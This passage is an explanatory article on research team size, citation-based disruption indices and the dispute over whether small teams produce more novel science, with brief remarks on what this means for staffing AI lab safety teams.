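# Research team size, novelty and productivity, and what the evidence implies for AI safety teams

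## What do researchers measure when they study teams, new ideas and research output?

The science of science uses large records of papers, patents, grants and careers to study how people do research and what it yields. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists all work on it. *Science of science* (2018), a review by Santo Fortunato and colleagues, describes the field as a search through large-scale data for patterns, some of which hold everywhere and some only in particular disciplines. These patterns interest funders and employers, who have to decide how many people to hire and how to group them.

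Researchers disagree about whether small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ones. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) defends this claim, and *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) rejects it. Each generation must also learn more than the last before it can contribute. *How to Play the Science Game* (Kelchtermans, Lopes-Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports that scholars often give this "burden of knowledge" as the reason teams have grown. Economists who compare the growth of a technology with the number of people working on it estimate that each researcher now produces less progress than before.

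Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A safety team is the staff at such a lab whose main job is to study, test for or prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of its models. If safety work lags behind what the models can do, the lab can hire more people for it, but whether that works depends partly on what the lab lacks. Extra staff can plausibly run known tests on each new model faster. The lab may also need methods that nobody has thought of yet, and all three findings give some reason to doubt that twice the people would produce twice as many new methods. However, the evidence comes mostly from published science and patents, and much of a safety team's work never becomes a paper.

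### What the records contain

A publication database holds one entry for each paper. The technical appendix to the US National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) lists an entry's contents as title, authors, the authors' institutions, journal, year and references. If paper B has paper A in its reference list, then A has received a citation from B. Since every entry includes the paper's references, a computer can join tens of millions of papers into one network and count the citations each has received. Patent records work in much the same way, with inventors in place of authors.

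Researchers mostly use three databases, Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex, and the choice matters. A comparison that the Board quotes found 27 million documents in Scopus and 23 million in Web of Science, with 18 million in both. Scopus requires an English title and abstract, so it undercounts work from countries that publish in other languages. The Board also excludes journals and conference proceedings with doubtful editorial standards, which has removed between 5% and 9% of articles every year since 2014. It leaves out working papers too, a real gap for AI, where researchers release much of their work as preprints. No database records projects that failed and published nothing, so the averages below leave them out.

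### How teams grew, and what happened to their citations

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, is the standard account of the growth of teams. They used 19.9 million papers from Web of Science, going back to 1955 in the sciences, and 2.1 million US patents from 1975 onwards, and counted any paper or patent with more than one author or inventor as the work of a team. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields.

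Expensive equipment cannot fully explain the growth of teams, because teams also grew in fields that don't need it. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The share in mathematics rose from 19% to 57%. The average number of authors on a computer science paper rose from 1.32 to 2.39, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3. Only the arts and humanities changed little, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers. Wuchty and his co-authors estimated that growth in the number of scientists accounts for roughly 9% of the increase they observed, because a doubling of a science or engineering subfield was associated with teams only about 2% larger.

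Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, followed journal articles in Scopus over 121 years and found that the number of authors per paper rose in all 332 fields, with no sign of slowing. By 2020 most broad fields averaged at least four authors a paper, and immunology and microbiology averaged six. These are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the author counts and then convert back. Thelwall and Maflahi used them because a few papers from giant collaborations would distort an ordinary mean. The ATLAS collaboration in particle physics, for example, had 2,862 people. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) shows this distortion in a selection of fields from 1991 to 2024, where the mean rose from four authors to about eight while the median rose only from three to five.

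The 2007 study also compared the citations that teams and solo authors received. For each field and period, the researchers divided the average number of citations to team papers by the average to solo papers, so a ratio above 1 means team papers were cited more. In science and engineering, the ratio rose from 1.7 in 1955 to 2.1 in 2000. Growth in team size alone doesn't explain the rise, because the ratio for papers with exactly two authors also rose, from 1.30 in the 1950s to 1.74 in the 1990s. Teams also have more members who can later cite their own work, but removing self-citations lowered the ratio by only 5 to 10%.

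The change was larger among the most heavily cited papers. In the 1950s, these papers in science and engineering were more likely to come from a solo author than from a team. By the late 1990s, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

None of this proves that adding an author makes a paper better. Good projects may attract collaborators, and teams may have more money and more colleagues who already know the work. Thelwall and Maflahi, reviewing later studies, report that the citation advantage of co-authored papers varies between fields and countries, and that the reasons for it are still poorly understood.

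### Team size, group size and research effort

Team size is the number of authors on one paper or inventors on one patent. Group size is the number of people in one laboratory or department, who may form many teams. Research effort is the total number of researchers in a field, industry or economy, or the spending on them. For example, a university department of 100 people whose papers have five authors each has a team size of five and a group size of 100. It contributes 100 researchers to a research effort that may total tens of thousands.

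Each of these can change without the others. If the department of 100 hires another 100 people and everyone keeps writing papers in teams of five, group size doubles but team size stays the same. If nobody joins but members start putting ten names on each paper, team size doubles. Research effort stays flat in the second case, and would also stay flat in the first if all the recruits came from rival departments in the same field.

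People easily confuse the size of a research group with the size of a project team, which could lead a lab to make bad hiring decisions. A company that increases its safety staff from 50 to 100 has enlarged the group, but it can decide separately whether to enlarge its project teams. A comparison of two-author with ten-author papers therefore cannot by itself settle whether to hire.

The people who write a paper together often come from more than one research group. For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked heads of biology laboratories in the UK how many people worked for them and then looked up their publications. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 people, including the head, but their papers averaged 9.3 authors because so many were collaborations. The head of the group was first or last author, the usual positions for a project leader in biology, on only about half of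 the papers.

Institution size is a poor measure of team size. Larger institutions tend to produce papers with more authors, but *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (2020) followed institutions over time and found that the strength of this link varied a good deal between them.

The choice of unit can also affect whether studies find that output grows faster than size, which matters to funders. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* sorted studies by whether they looked at individual investigators, research teams, departments or whole universities. Of 13 studies of universities and research institutes with a single overall conclusion, nine found that output grew more than in proportion to size. Of the 12 such studies of research teams, three found more than proportional growth, three found less and three found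 proportional growth. Two others found that productivity rose with size and then fell, and one had no clear result.

Counting the names on an author list is an imperfect measure of team size, because some listed authors did little and some people who did a lot appear only in the acknowledgements. Thelwall and Maflahi mention gift authorships, and laboratory heads who sign as last author for their general management without having contributed to the study. If these practices have become more common, part of the recorded growth in team size comes from adding names without adding people who did the research.

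### Citations, novelty and progress per researcher

Research output, like team size, is hard to measure. Citation counts are the easiest measure to get from the records, and researchers usually assume that a citation marks influence. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by surveying 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations they had made. For 54% of these citations, the authors reported that the cited work had had little or no influence on them. In the journal version, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, the group warns that a paper with 1,000 citations may be only slightly more influential than one with 100 if most of the 1,000 reflect little or no influence.

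In practice, they found something closer to the opposite. Weak citations tended to go to lightly cited papers and strong ones to heavily cited papers, so citation counts seem to rank papers roughly correctly and may even understate the lead of the top ones. This evidence is somewhat circular, since scientists may read a paper more closely because it is famous.

Citation habits also differ by type of document. Conference papers generally receive fewer citations than journal articles, and the National Science Board excludes them when it computes a country's share of highly cited work, except in computer and information sciences, where they make up too much of the literature to leave out. Wuchty and his co-authors point out that examiners add most of the citations in patents, and that applicants have a motive to omit some because citing earlier work can narrow the patent.

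Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a work contained anything new. James Evans, who led the 2019 study behind the small-team finding, illustrated this to The Scientist magazine with review articles, which collect many citations but rarely change the direction of a field. Novelty is how unusual a work's ideas, or their combination, are when it appears, so in principle a researcher can score it on the day of publication. A highly novel paper may never be read. The 2019 study looked at whether later papers cited a work alone or together with the work it built on. This measure depends on citations but not on how many there are, and it does not measure novelty in the sense above.

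Economists measure progress per researcher for a whole field or industry, not for single papers. They call it research productivity and define it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Suppose 1,000 people work on a crop and its yield grows by 2% a year. If 4,000 people work on it a generation later and the yield still grows by 2% a year, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

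Papers per head is a misleading measure of output when author lists grow, as they have in astronomy. According to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), the number of papers in a year divided by the number of authors fell from over 2 in the nineteenth century to 0.3 in 2025. Over the same period, the average number of authors on a paper rose from about one to about ten. Together, the 2025 figures imply that the average astronomer appeared on about three papers that year, more than in the nineteenth century. The ratio fell because author lists lengthened, and neither papers per head nor papers per astronomer measures how much more astronomers learned about the sky.

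## Do small teams open new directions while large teams develop existing ones?

Citation counts and papers per person can't separate work that starts a line of research from work that refines one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to separate them by checking what later authors cited alongside each work. Later authors cite a disruptive work without its predecessors, because it has displaced them, but cite a developmental work together with the predecessors it extends. From more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, Wu and colleagues concluded that small teams more often disrupt a field and large teams more often develop it. Huang and Xie call this finding largely an artifact of measurement, while Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend it in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*.

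Wu and his co-authors illustrated the distinction with two physics papers that have about the same number of citations. A 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed a model of self-organised criticality, the tendency of some systems to drift on their own to the brink of sudden change. Most later authors cite it without citing anything from its reference list. A 1995 paper reported that sodium gas had formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one. Later authors almost always cite it together with the 1920s papers by Bose and Einstein that set out the theory. Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for that experiment, so a developmental paper can matter as much as a disruptive one.

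### How the disruption index works

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, devised the score for US patents. They wanted to distinguish inventions that make earlier technology obsolete from inventions that make it more useful. To score a work, a computer finds every later work that cites it or cites anything in its reference list, and counts three groups:

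- N_F is the number of later works that cite the scored work and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the scored work and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it together with one of its references, and 120 cite only the references. D is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120), or 0.20. D would be 1 if every later paper cited the work alone, and −1 if every later paper cited it together with its references. Papers that cite only the references (N_R) appear only in the denominator, so they pull D towards zero. If there had been 1,200 of them, D would have been 0.03.

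Funk and Owen-Smith's examples fall near opposite ends of the scale. Columbia University's patent on a method for inserting foreign genes into cells had nearly 340 citations by 2010. Only one of the citing patents also cited its predecessors, and 14 others cited the predecessors but not Columbia's patent, which scored 0.95. A Monsanto patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's herbicide had 150 citations, all from patents that also cited its predecessors, and it scored −0.85.

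D measures the direction of a work's influence but not the amount. IBM's patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope scored 1.00 with five citations, and the patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, scored 1.00 with 42. Neither cited an earlier patent, and the formula gives any such work a score of 1 as soon as someone cites it.

Wu and colleagues extended the index to papers and checked it against expert opinion. The 877 Nobel-winning papers in their data averaged 0.10, in the top 2%. They asked 20 scholars in various fields to name disruptive and developmental papers. The 104 papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21, and the 86 named as developmental averaged −0.01. If one paper were drawn from each list, the index would score the disruptive one higher about 83% of the time. However, the interviewers had first shown the scholars the two physics papers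 as examples, so the survey tests whether D fits Wu and colleagues' own definition of disruption.

### Scores by team size

Fewer than 27 million of the 65 million works received a score. The researchers couldn't score papers that nobody had cited. They used only patents from 2002 onwards because earlier records do not show who added each citation. They could link only a tiny fraction of software projects to one another.

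| | Collected | Scored | Years scored | What counts as a citation | Fall in D from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 43.7 million | 24.2 million | 1954–2014 | An entry in the reference list | 70 percentile points |
| Patents | 4.9 million | 2.5 million | 2002–2014 | An earlier patent listed by the applicant | 30 percentile points |
| Software | 16.0 million | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | A copy of another project's code | 50 percentile points |

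The table gives percentiles because raw scores are mostly close to zero. More than twice as many papers score below zero as above it, and a score of exactly zero falls at the 70th percentile. In all three data sets, the average percentile fell with each additional team member.

The falls in the last column include very large teams, but teams of ten or fewer wrote 98% of the papers, so the range from one to ten matters most. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, wrote in The Conversation that the effect is already visible in that range. If team size made no difference, 5% of papers from teams of every size would rank among the 5% most disruptive. Instead, 8.6% of solo papers did, compared with only 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Wu and his co-authors describe solo papers as 72% more likely to be highly disruptive, but that is relative to the 5% baseline, not to larger teams.

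Citations, unlike disruption, increased with team size. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but ten-person teams were 50% more likely to do so. The link between team size and disruption was stronger among the most cited papers. Heavily cited papers from small teams were the most disruptive of all, and those from large teams were the most developmental.

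*SciSciNet*, which introduces a public data collection for the science of science, reports the same pattern in 48.6 million publications. Errors in the original data or code are therefore an unlikely explanation. The paper uses the same index, D, so its result doesn't show whether D measures the right thing.

### Do patents and software measure the same thing?

The patent result depends on whether the citations counted are those listed by applicants or those added by patent examiners. Wu and his co-authors excluded examiners' citations because, in their view, examiners cite competing technologies rather than the ones an inventor drew on. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), compared both kinds using patents from 2009. As teams grew, D fell with applicants' citations but rose with examiners'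 citations.

Funk and Owen-Smith had also found that scores rose slightly with team size. Across 2.8 million patents granted between 1977 and 2005, each additional inventor was associated with a score about 0.005 higher, after controlling for the number of earlier patents cited and other factors. This effect is small compared with the typical spread of scores, 0.23, but it is in the opposite direction from the 2019 study's. The patent evidence therefore supports the small-team finding only if applicants' citations are the better guide. They may be, since applicants know what they used and, as Funk and Owen-Smith point out, risk an invalid patent if they don't acknowledge related work.

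The software evidence is weaker still. The projects were hosted on GitHub, where any user can "fork" a project, which means making a personal copy of its code. The researchers recorded project A as citing project B if a core member of A forked B while working on A. A core member was anyone who had made more edits than the project's average contributor.

A fork made during work on A doesn't show that A uses anything from B. Programmers also fork for reasons that have little to do with building something new. *DeepFork* (2019), drawing on earlier research, gives contributing to the original project as the main reason, and *Fork Entropy* (2022) also lists fixing bugs, adding features and keeping copies. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) looked at the most popular fork of each project it studied and found that most had attracted little interest. It explains that people probably made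 them only to submit changes or keep a backup. The 2019 study would count a fork made to fix a bug in B as a sign that another project had built on B. Programmers also build on each other's work by importing it as a library, which leaves no fork.

The GitHub scores look unlike those for papers, because 69% of the 26,900 projects had the highest possible score of 1. The researchers could not single out a top 5%, so they compared the share of projects scoring 1. They scored about one in 600 of the projects they had collected, over a period of only about three years. The decline with team size did appear across seven programming languages and four sizes of code base, but it describes who copies whose code on GitHub. That is weak evidence about which teams open new directions, so the case for small teams rests mainly on the papers.

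### Controls for field, year and type of article

Wu and colleagues tested whether field, publication year or type of paper could explain the difference in disruption between small and large teams. Disruption fell with team size in every period and in about 90% of disciplines. Subject matter varies less within a journal, and disruption still fell with team size in 86% of 10,907 journals.

Engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions. This may be because researchers in those fields publish much of their work in conference proceedings, while the Web of Science data covered only journals, but the study cannot confirm this.

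Small teams might also write more theory papers, which might be cited differently. To check, the researchers used figures as a rough sign of empirical work in 4,258 papers from a preprint server. Scores fell with team size both in the 2,756 papers with figures and in the 1,502 without. They also fell with team size among review articles, so the pattern can't be explained by reviews often having only one or two authors.

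Other checks concerned the index itself. Large teams cite themselves more often, with self-citations averaging 2.9% for solo papers and about 30% for papers with 50 or more authors. The decline remained when self-citations were removed, when only well-cited references were counted, and when citations were allowed to accumulate for anywhere from five to 40 years. None of these checks held the length of the reference list constant, which is the central issue in the 2026 dispute.

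### The same scientist in small and large teams

Even within one field and year, people who work in small teams may differ from those who work in large ones. Perhaps scientists with unusual ideas prefer to work alone. Their papers would then score high because of who wrote them, and a manager would gain nothing by splitting a large team into small ones.

The researchers controlled for differences in originality between scientists by comparing each scientist's papers with one another, a method called author fixed effects. If a scientist wrote one paper in a team of two and another in a team of eight, the analysis tests whether the first scores higher than the second. It doesn't matter whether she is more original than her colleagues, because her papers are compared only with her own.

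The 2019 study applied it to about 38 million author identities and 96 million author-paper pairs, and disruption still fell as teams grew after controlling for field and year. Wu and colleagues had estimated the size of the effect in 2017, using 88,863 scholars with Google Scholar profiles. Each additional team member went with a fall in D of 0.00027 across all scholars and 0.00018 within the same scholar's papers. About two thirds of the association therefore held within the same person's work, and the other third came from differences between people. Adding 100 variables describing each paper's topic, taken from its title and abstract, changed the within-person figure only to 0.00017.

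A small change in D can move a paper a long way in the ranking. At 0.00027 per person, going from one author to ten lowers D by about 0.0024 on a scale from −1 to +1. The average review article and the average original article differ by only 0.0017, yet they are 31 percentile points apart. However, such a small change may correspond to only a few different choices by later authors about what to cite.

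The within-person comparison controls for traits that a scientist carries from one project to the next, such as talent or taste for risk, but not for the choice of project. The same scientist may pursue a speculative idea with one colleague and join a team of 12 to extend an established experiment. Her papers would then show the pattern even if team size itself had no effect. Wu and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that their topic controls might miss detailed differences between projects. Because scientists were not assigned to teams at random, the study cannot settle whether team size causes the pattern.

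The equation behind the "two thirds" does not control for year of publication, although teams grew and average disruption fell over the decades. A long career would show both trends together, whatever the cause. The 2019 regressions do control for year, but they depend on a program that matches papers to people, and 78% of its matches were correct when checked against researchers' own records. The program also identifies members of large teams more easily, because it uses shared co-authors as a clue.

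Anita Woolley, who studies teamwork at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Scientist it was "pretty compelling" that the effect persisted after such controls. The 2019 paper concludes that most of the difference appears to arise "as a consequence of team size itself". That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The comparison makes it unlikely that small teams score higher only because different people work in them, but cutting the headcount of an existing project would not necessarily make it more disruptive.

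### Older ideas and later recognition

Wu and colleagues proposed that small teams disrupt more because they look for ideas in different places. Small teams cite older and less popular work, while large teams cite recent work that is already widely known. Among solo papers, 7.2% were in the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers. The same tendency appeared in patents and software.

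This evidence is not fully independent of the disruption scores. When a paper builds on a famous recent result, thousands of later authors will cite that result without citing the new paper, which increases N_R and pulls a positive D towards zero. Others will cite both, which increases N_B. A paper that builds on a forgotten result avoids both effects. On *Small Teams Disrupt*, a web page about the project, Wu recalls picturing a disruptive paper as one that outshines its own references, and realising that if small teams were more disruptive, they should be building on older and less visible work. The observed pattern fits that prediction. It may reflect where small teams find new ideas, or partly how obscure references affect the index.

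Small teams also wait longer for recognition. The researchers measured the delay with a "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high when other scientists ignore a paper for years and then cite it in a burst. Papers by one or two people had an average percentile on this index twice that of papers by ten. Disruptive papers show a similar delay. Among 166,310 papers from 1970, the more disruptive ones received fewer citations over the first ten years and more over 30 years or longer.

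Disruptive papers were more likely than developmental ones to end up among the least cited tenth, whatever the size of the team and almost regardless of how long after publication citations were counted. They were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%, but only after about 30 years. An employer who judges researchers on citations after five years would therefore tend to favour developmental work.

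Large teams later build on successful small-team papers. The researchers picked 2,640 papers by three or fewer authors that had been rarely cited for a long time and then became very highly cited. Large teams wrote 657,946 papers citing them, and large teams' share of the citations rose as the cited papers aged. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because the share of papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% to 37% between 1954 and 2014.

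Evans suggested to Physics World that small teams take risks because they cannot compete with large ones at extending previous work, and that disagreements in large teams steer members towards what they already have in common. Walsh's explanation is that a small team has less money and fewer careers at stake. Neither explanation can be tested with citation records. Small teams do not lead on every measure of originality. In the same study, unusual combinations of journals in the reference list became slowly more common as teams grew to about ten people, and much less common beyond that size.

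### Should funders support more small teams?

Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that science needs both kinds of team. Some projects, such as experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, are too expensive for all but huge collaborations, and large teams turn promising ideas into reliable results. The three were concerned that small teams are disappearing while funders favour large ones. Owen-Smith, who helped devise the index but did not take part in the study, also told The Scientist that science needs a mix.

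In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans urged funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and fund many smaller, largely disconnected efforts. He expects most of them to fail, and thinks funders should accept this in exchange for an occasional major discovery.

Giving grants to small teams may not be enough to get disruptive work. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged support from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. Small teams' papers in this group were no more disruptive than large teams' papers, and the funded papers as a whole averaged near the bottom 31% on D. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or teams may feel bound to deliver what they promised even after a better idea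 comes along. The data cannot separate these explanations from each other, or from the possibility that funders choose projects that were developmental from the start.

The case for funding many small efforts also depends on how much work each paper takes and how often projects fail, neither of which the study measured. A paper by ten people may take more or less than ten times the work of a solo paper. The study also leaves out the third of papers that nobody cited and every project that never produced a paper. If small teams fail more often, as Evans expects, the scores of their cited papers overstate what a funder would get for its money.

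## Is the small-team advantage real, or produced by the way it is measured?

Authors influence their paper's disruption index through the number of earlier works they cite. Critics of the 2019 study argue that large teams score lower mainly because they write longer reference lists. The study's defenders answer that the difference remains when the lists are equally long. In October 2026 the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same database, OpenAlex.

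### How a longer reference list lowers D

In the earlier worked example, 60 later papers cite a paper alone (N_F), 20 cite it together with one of its references (N_B) and 120 cite only the references (N_R), so D is 0.20. Suppose the paper had cited more earlier works but was otherwise identical. Some of the 60 papers would also cite one of the added works, and would move from N_F to N_B. Papers that cite the added works but not this paper would join N_R. If ten papers move and N_R grows to 270, D falls to (50 − 30) / (50 + 30 + 270), or 0.06, although the same 80 papers still cite the work.

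Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rearranged the formula so that the two effects appear separately:

D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] ÷ [1 + N_R / (N_F + N_B)]

The numerator compares papers that cite the work alone with papers that cite it alongside its predecessors, and it lies between −1 and +1. The denominator has no upper limit. In the example, moving ten papers halves the numerator from 0.50 to 0.25, and the larger N_R raises the denominator from 2.5 to 4.4. Petersen and his co-authors show that the denominator grows roughly in line with the length of reference lists. D therefore drifts towards zero as lists lengthen, regardless of what the papers contributed.

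Reference lists have grown longer, with articles in *Nature* averaging 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The number of papers also grows by about 3% a year, and together the two trends double the total number of citations roughly every 14 years. This growth is called citation inflation. Teams grew over the same decades, so large teams could score lower in a study that doesn't fully separate team size from citation inflation, even if team size had no effect.

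To test whether citation inflation alone can lower D, Petersen and colleagues simulated citation networks in which papers had no content, so none could be more original than another. Average D kept falling in the ten networks where reference lists kept growing. In ten others, the researchers capped the lists at 34 references about two thirds of the way through, and D stopped falling and began to rise.

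They also looked for published articles that differed in the length of their reference lists but in little else. From 2011 the journal *PNAS* offered authors a long online-only format, PNAS Plus, alongside its normal one, and its editors handled submissions to both in the same way. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, those in the long format averaged 57 references and the others 41. The long articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists accounted for the whole gap. Authors chose the format themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways the data don't record, but they were similar in team size and citations.

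### The five-year window

Petersen and his co-authors had shown that reference lists affect D, so they estimated the effect of team size again with reference and citation counts held constant. They used 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 with one to 25 authors, and compared each paper with others from the same journal and year. D now rose slowly from three authors upwards, and the team effect turned from negative to positive at eight. Papers with 25 authors scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average). The researchers considered the effect too small to guide policy on teams.

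Lin, Li and Wu reproduced the positive result in 2025 but objected that it was based only on citations from a paper's first five years. The 2019 study had found that small teams' papers take longer to be recognised, so counting only early citations would favour large teams. Lin, Li and Wu applied the same kind of model, with the same controls for references and citations, to 1.9 million papers from six years between 1995 and 2019, counting citations up to 2020. Team size had a positive effect for papers with five years of citations and a negative effect for those with ten or more.

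Papers from 2000 and 2015 differ in more than the time they have had to collect citations. Lin, Li and Wu therefore scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long citation window, and the effect of team size on D again changed from positive to negative. There is a good case for the long window, because D keeps changing as long as a paper and its references collect citations. Their reply leaves open whether the negative effect is any larger than the positive one it replaced.

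### One question, 320 analyses

The two sides used different data, controls and citation windows, so a reader could not tell which difference produced the disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran all 320 combinations of the disputed choices on a single set of papers, a method called multiverse analysis. They varied the citation window, controls for citation counts, controls for reference counts, the treatment of extreme papers, the use of author fixed effects and the definition of D. The five versions of D required a later paper to share at least one, two, three, four or five of the scored work's references before it counted towards N_B.

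The researchers accepted a small sample to get clean data. Of 8.6 million publications from 2000 to 2005, only 187,103 had every cited work in the database. Further exclusions left 108,322 papers, all with at least ten references.

In this sample, D fell by 0.024 standard deviations with each added author in an analysis modelled on the 2019 study, and rose by 0.006 in one modelled on that of Petersen and his co-authors. Of the 320 results, 222 were negative and statistically significant, 38 were positive and significant, and 60 were not significant. The table shows how much each choice changed the estimated effect of one more author on average, in standard deviations of D.

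| Choice | Average change in the team effect |
|---|---|
| Compare each author's papers only with one another | −0.0075 |
| Count a later paper in N_B only if it shares five references, not one | +0.0077 |
| Control for citation counts | +0.0049 |
| Count all citations to 2023, not just five years | +0.0017 |
| Control for reference counts | +0.0013 |
| Exclude extreme papers | +0.0007 |

Reference counts, the main point of dispute, made little difference here. The citation window also made little difference, and lengthening it raised the estimate slightly, whereas Lin, Li and Wu had found the opposite. This suggests that the window cannot be the whole reason the two sides disagree, although it does not directly test Lin, Li and Wu's argument, because the average includes many analyses that do not control for citations.

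Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the analyses they thought sound, which compared each author's papers with one another, controlled for citation counts and allowed at least ten years for citations. Of these 60 analyses, 58 gave a significant negative estimate and none gave a significant positive one. The estimates averaged a fall of 0.0091 standard deviations per author and ranged from almost nothing to 0.0154. Significance is easy to reach here because each paper appears once for each of its authors, so the method understates the uncertainty.

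At the average rate, a team of seven would score about 0.05 standard deviations below a team of two. The gap between an author at the 90th percentile for disruption and the median author was 0.30, about six times as large. An employer who cared about D would gain much more by choosing the right people than the right team size. Most of the papers were in biology and medicine, and only 1% were in engineering, so the result may not carry over to other fields.

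Leibel and Bornmann could not decide whether to hold reference counts constant, so half of their 60 analyses did and half did not. If long reference lists are only a habit of large teams, an analysis should remove their effect. However, a small team with a radical idea may have little earlier work to cite. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper proposing the h-index, now a standard measure of a scientist's record, had only six references. If short lists are partly a result of working on something new, holding reference counts constant removes some of the disruption the analysis is meant to detect. The dispute over reference lists depends on why small teams cite less, and citation records alone aren't enough to establish that.

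### Balancing the reference lists

Huang and Xie treated the length of a paper's reference list as a source of error. They studied 47.1 million papers with at least five references and at least one citation, and found that D falls steeply as lists lengthen, reaches its lowest point at about 30 references and then stays near zero. The curve looks much the same for teams of different sizes. When they shuffled the citations at random, which roughly preserved each paper's number of references and citations but removed any real pattern of influence, about 85% of the fall remained.

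Next they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists in every group had the same spread of lengths as those of solo papers, then recalculated D. Before this change, D fell as teams grew, but afterwards it rose, whether they counted citations for two, five, ten, 20 or 30 years or without limit. The long windows address the objection that Lin, Li and Wu had made to the earlier criticism.

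Random deletion probably corrects too much, though. Suppose a paper has 40 references, and most of the papers that cite it also cite one famous predecessor on the list. If its authors had been allowed only 20 references, they would surely have kept that one. Random deletion removes it half the time, and D then rises sharply because many citing papers move from N_B to N_F. Only papers by two or more authors lose references, so only their scores rise. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and call the exercise a diagnosis of the measure, not an estimate of the effect of team size.

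Their own figures also weaken the premise that larger teams write longer reference lists. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, solo papers had the longest lists on average of any team size. In the 1990s, they averaged 28.0 references, compared with 24.0 for papers with four authors. In the 2010s, every team size from six authors up averaged more references than solo papers. The averages hide some of the difference, because over the whole period solo papers are also the most likely to have very short lists, and D is highest for those. Even so, the 2019 study found that D fell with team size in every period, including decades when larger teams' lists were typically about as long as smaller teams' lists, or shorter.

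### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, the one-reference index (1D). It scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results, so a longer list no longer adds papers to a single large total. For one reference, the score is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

where N is the number of later papers that cite the scored paper, a is the number of those that also cite the reference, and b is the number that cite the reference but not the paper. This is the ordinary disruption index for a paper with only one reference.

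Large teams score higher on this measure. Average 1D rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and the rise appears in all four broad domains of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The supplementary material gives the rise as 0.019, about a third as large. Individual papers' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the gap between solo papers and the largest teams is between an eighth and two fifths of a standard deviation, depending on which figure is used.

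To check that 1D measures something real, Huang and Xie tested whether it could pick out papers that experts had singled out. They assembled six collections of such papers, from Nobel Prize papers to winners of "test of time" awards at computer science conferences. For each collection, they calculated how often a measure would rank a randomly chosen recognised paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A measure with no information would do so half the time, for a score of 0.50.

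| Collection | Papers tested | D | 1D | Number of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

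D did poorly, and for the last two collections it usually ranked the recognised paper below the ordinary one. The final column shows that 1D doesn't simply measure the length of the reference list. Huang and Xie don't report the same test for citation counts, which is a serious omission because prize-winning papers have far more citations than most.

### Does 1D partly restate citation counts?

The formula suggests that D depends partly on how often a paper is cited. Take a paper that cites a reference with 100 citations, and suppose that one in 20 of the papers citing this paper also cite the reference. If the paper has 20 citations, d is (20 − 2) / (20 + 99), or 0.15. If it has 1,000, d is (1,000 − 100) / (1,000 + 50), or 0.86. The pattern that D was designed to detect is the same in both cases, because 95% of the citing papers leave out the reference. The score rises because the paper's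 citation count has grown relative to the reference's.

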